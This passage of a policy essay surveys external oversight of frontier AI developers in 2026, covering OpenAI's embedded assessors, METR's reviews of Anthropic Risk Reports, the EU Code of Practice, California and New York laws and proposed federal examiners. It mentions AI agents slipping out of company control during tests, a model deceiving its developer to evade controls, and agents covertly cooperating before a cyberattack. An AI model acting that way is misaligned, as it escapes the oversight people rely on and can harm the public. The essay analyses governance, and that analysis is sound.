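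| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of what it did in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | A second assessment, of the monitors, depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and results, safety case documents, and researchers | Six weeks, with perhaps eight more in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
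| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and finding the causes of bad behaviour | Internals of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

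The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team resumed a dangerous test before anyone had reviewed it. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the assessment. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's accurate account may never be published.

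OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who has noticed something embarrassing must therefore expect the company to learn of the conversation, and may decide not to tell anyone. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

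thezvi was glad that the assessments were happening at all and thought the four organisations were good choices, but he did not accept that they fulfilled Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and their choice of people to talk to is limited. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

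Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, saying that an employee who could only talk to approved colleagues and had no Slack would hardly be an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself concedes in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

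Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. thezvi reports that they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and that OpenAI said it dismissed them over improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why they were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

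OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, stressed that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

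The critics are right about the pledge, because employees have broader access than one training run or a list of approved researchers. The narrow scope is easier to defend as research. METR may learn more from studying OpenAI's largest run closely than from a brief review of the whole company, and failures during training and testing caused much of the trouble in 2026.

The outside assessments leave out the approval process. No assessor is assigned to find out whether the Safety Advisory Group saw a model before staff used it, or who accepted the remaining risk. Transluce's possible second assessment comes closest to covering this, as it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

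### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A Risk Report gives outside reviewers something more definite to examine because Anthropic has already written down its argument and conclusion. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot version on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. It reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and, in May, the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report.

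METR asks of each major claim, among other things, whether Anthropic has provided enough information to support it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. There was a lot of this evidence in February, including private tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the published report.

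METR lists that review as published on 8 May, more than two months after the report. It published its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November. Reviews this late can improve the next assessment and correct the public record, but the company may already be using a newer model.

Five days after METR's November review, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold. METR does not deserve all the credit, because the company was already working on its own assessment. But a detailed outside opinion was circulating when Anthropic decided, which would have made it harder to defend an answer that merely suited the company.

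SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, after a pilot review of the previous one. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so for now its role is closer to an adviser's than to METR's. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

### Who is responsible under European law

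The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies must meet these duties whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter has more to say about internal responsibility than any of the American laws. A signatory must divide responsibility for severe risks into four roles:

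- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to executives whose own work creates the risk, such as a head of research or product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one senior executive who does not also run research or product development.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who checks for the board whether the arrangements work.

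This is close to the three lines model from finance, with the board added. It would fill the gap left by OpenAI's lack of an internal audit function, and it would stop a company from assigning monitoring to the person in charge of research. For example, Jared Kaplan is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer. He could own the risk under the code, but someone else would probably have to do the monitoring.

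OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the published summary of its European arrangements, gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. It does not identify the executives responsible for managing the risk, monitoring it or providing assurance. OpenAI may have named them in the fuller documents that the EU's AI Office receives.

A company must send the AI Office a report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, or slightly later in some circumstances, but it does not need approval first. After release, the European Commission can ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that fails to comply. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. They are more limited for a research model that the company never offers in Europe, such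 as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first in the United States, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government verify their claims. The evidence companies disclose is meant to help lawmakers write better rules later.

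| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named responsibilities | Oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, assurance | No particular officer; the company describes its internal governance | No particular officer |
| Publication | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed | Framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Framework, and a report with each new model |
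| Internal use | Risk assessment throughout the life of a covered model | Framework must cover it; regular summaries go to the state | Framework must cover it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; yearly information about the company's policy | Protection for staff who work on severe risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No separate protection |
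| Audits | Internal assurance, with external assurance where appropriate | None required | None required |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest the law comes to requiring approval before internal use. The company chooses who approves and what counts as a refusal, so a company that publishes a weak procedure and follows it complies with the law.

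Publishing a framework has some legal force because SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. OpenAI has written that its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on launches, so it would risk breaking the law if it skipped the group and claimed otherwise. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to word them vaguely, which might help explain why OpenAI's legal framework uses the word "may" so often.

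California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has occurred. The part most relevant to 2026 covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The July attack injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so a company's lawyers could argue about whether it was reportable.

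The whistleblower rules are narrow too, protecting only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. An engineer from another team who notices an odd message board might have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, keep them informed of progress and report to directors and officers every quarter.

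California's first big case over the attack relies on older laws. On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed with its assessors, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. He blamed a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

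Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 cases, which OpenAI itself had reported to his office, of agents slipping out of the company's control during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of them. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Finally, it wants injunctions, which could matter far more than the fines because a court could forbid certain tests until OpenAI had better safeguards. A ruling on the allegations could take years.

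### Federal testing and the White House accord

Federal policy relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would have allowed time to recheck a late change like the one to GPT-5.5's safeguards. But a company can offer less time or none, and officials who find a problem can only try to persuade it to delay the release.

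*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it. The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a detailed test for help with biological weapons could itself be useful to an attacker, and developers might train their models to pass it. But it could still publish the subjects it tests, the level of ability that causes concern and what happens when a model reaches that level. Without this information, customers learn very little from a company's statement that the government has tested its model.

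The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should accept high-stakes AI outputs only on evidence they can verify, not on faith in institutions. The same argument applies to a government's private assurance that a model is safe.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is not legally binding. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so keeping the committee promise would be a bigger change for Meta and xAI, which have no known equivalent.

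Anthropic describes the accord's promise of outside scrutiny as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which lets a company choose either. An auditor would normally check a company against a standard and report whether it complied, while an evaluator can investigate whatever question the two sides agree on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since presented their outside assessments as part of keeping the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the four agreements support its commitments under the accord. If such assessments are enough, a company can satisfy the accord without anyone checking whether its required approvals took place.

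### Government examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal from November, would put federal examiners inside companies developing the most advanced models. The proposal compares these examiners to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. It goes further than the other American arrangements because the examiners would work for the government, and companies could not choose them or limit their access.

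As a first step, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define a common scale of danger levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories that handle more dangerous germs need stricter containment. If Heron reached a high level for cyberattacks during training, the examiners would check its sandbox and the protection of its weights while training continued.

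This would address two of the worst problems of 2026. OpenAI had no published safeguards for a Critical model when it found it was about to have one. It also was not monitoring the July test, because staff had underestimated the model. An examiner with a rulebook could have asked about both before anything went wrong.

Under the proposal, examiners would "make sure" that companies follow the rules and deal with national security risks before they become threats. It does not specify whether a training run or release must wait for the examiners' agreement, or who decides when the company disputes a finding. Its penalties for concealing or recklessly ignoring serious risks apply only to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. The power to block could be divided as it is in nuclear regulation, where inspectors stationed at an American plant report what they see and their agency, the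 Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can order a shutdown. This would keep one examiner from halting a company alone, but the agency would have to be able to respond within hours.

Examiners who follow a model from the start should delay developers less than officials who first see it 30 days before launch, because they can raise problems while these are still easy to fix. They could approve routine variants as a group and examine closely only the models that reach a new level. A serious dispute would still hold up a launch, and should, since that is the system's purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both survived pauses of weeks, though developers would object to being slowed down.

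Expertise is a harder problem, because even the companies, which can pay far more than a government, struggle to find enough people who understand these models. Krell's complaint about six evaluators at one laboratory would also apply to federal examiners at half a dozen laboratories. Six months is also very little time to write a hazard scale, given how often OpenAI and Anthropic have had to revise their own thresholds.

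But the British experience suggests that a government can recruit capable people. Transformer credits the AI Security Institute with immense technical expertise. The institute did not get to test the final version of GPT-5.5, but a legal right of access would solve that problem. OpenAI itself has asked for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

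A federal examiner with a security clearance and a legal duty of confidence could see the model architecture that Anthropic withholds from METR, and the company would have less reason to fear that its methods would reach a rival. But bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, and reports on AI companies might be too. Companies could then face a stronger check while the public learns less about what it finds. It would make sense to keep independent evaluators who can publish their findings, and to require the federal examiners to disclose at least when they have found a company in breach.

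Examiners would also answer to an administration, and the current one opposes binding rules on AI. The November 2026 elections made a law more likely but did not remove that obstacle. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

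Wiblin thinks strong rules are out of reach at the present level of concern, but he sees signs of larger majorities for protecting whistleblowers and for mandatory incident reports to Congress. Both would help outsiders learn of a failure sooner, though neither would let them stop a release.
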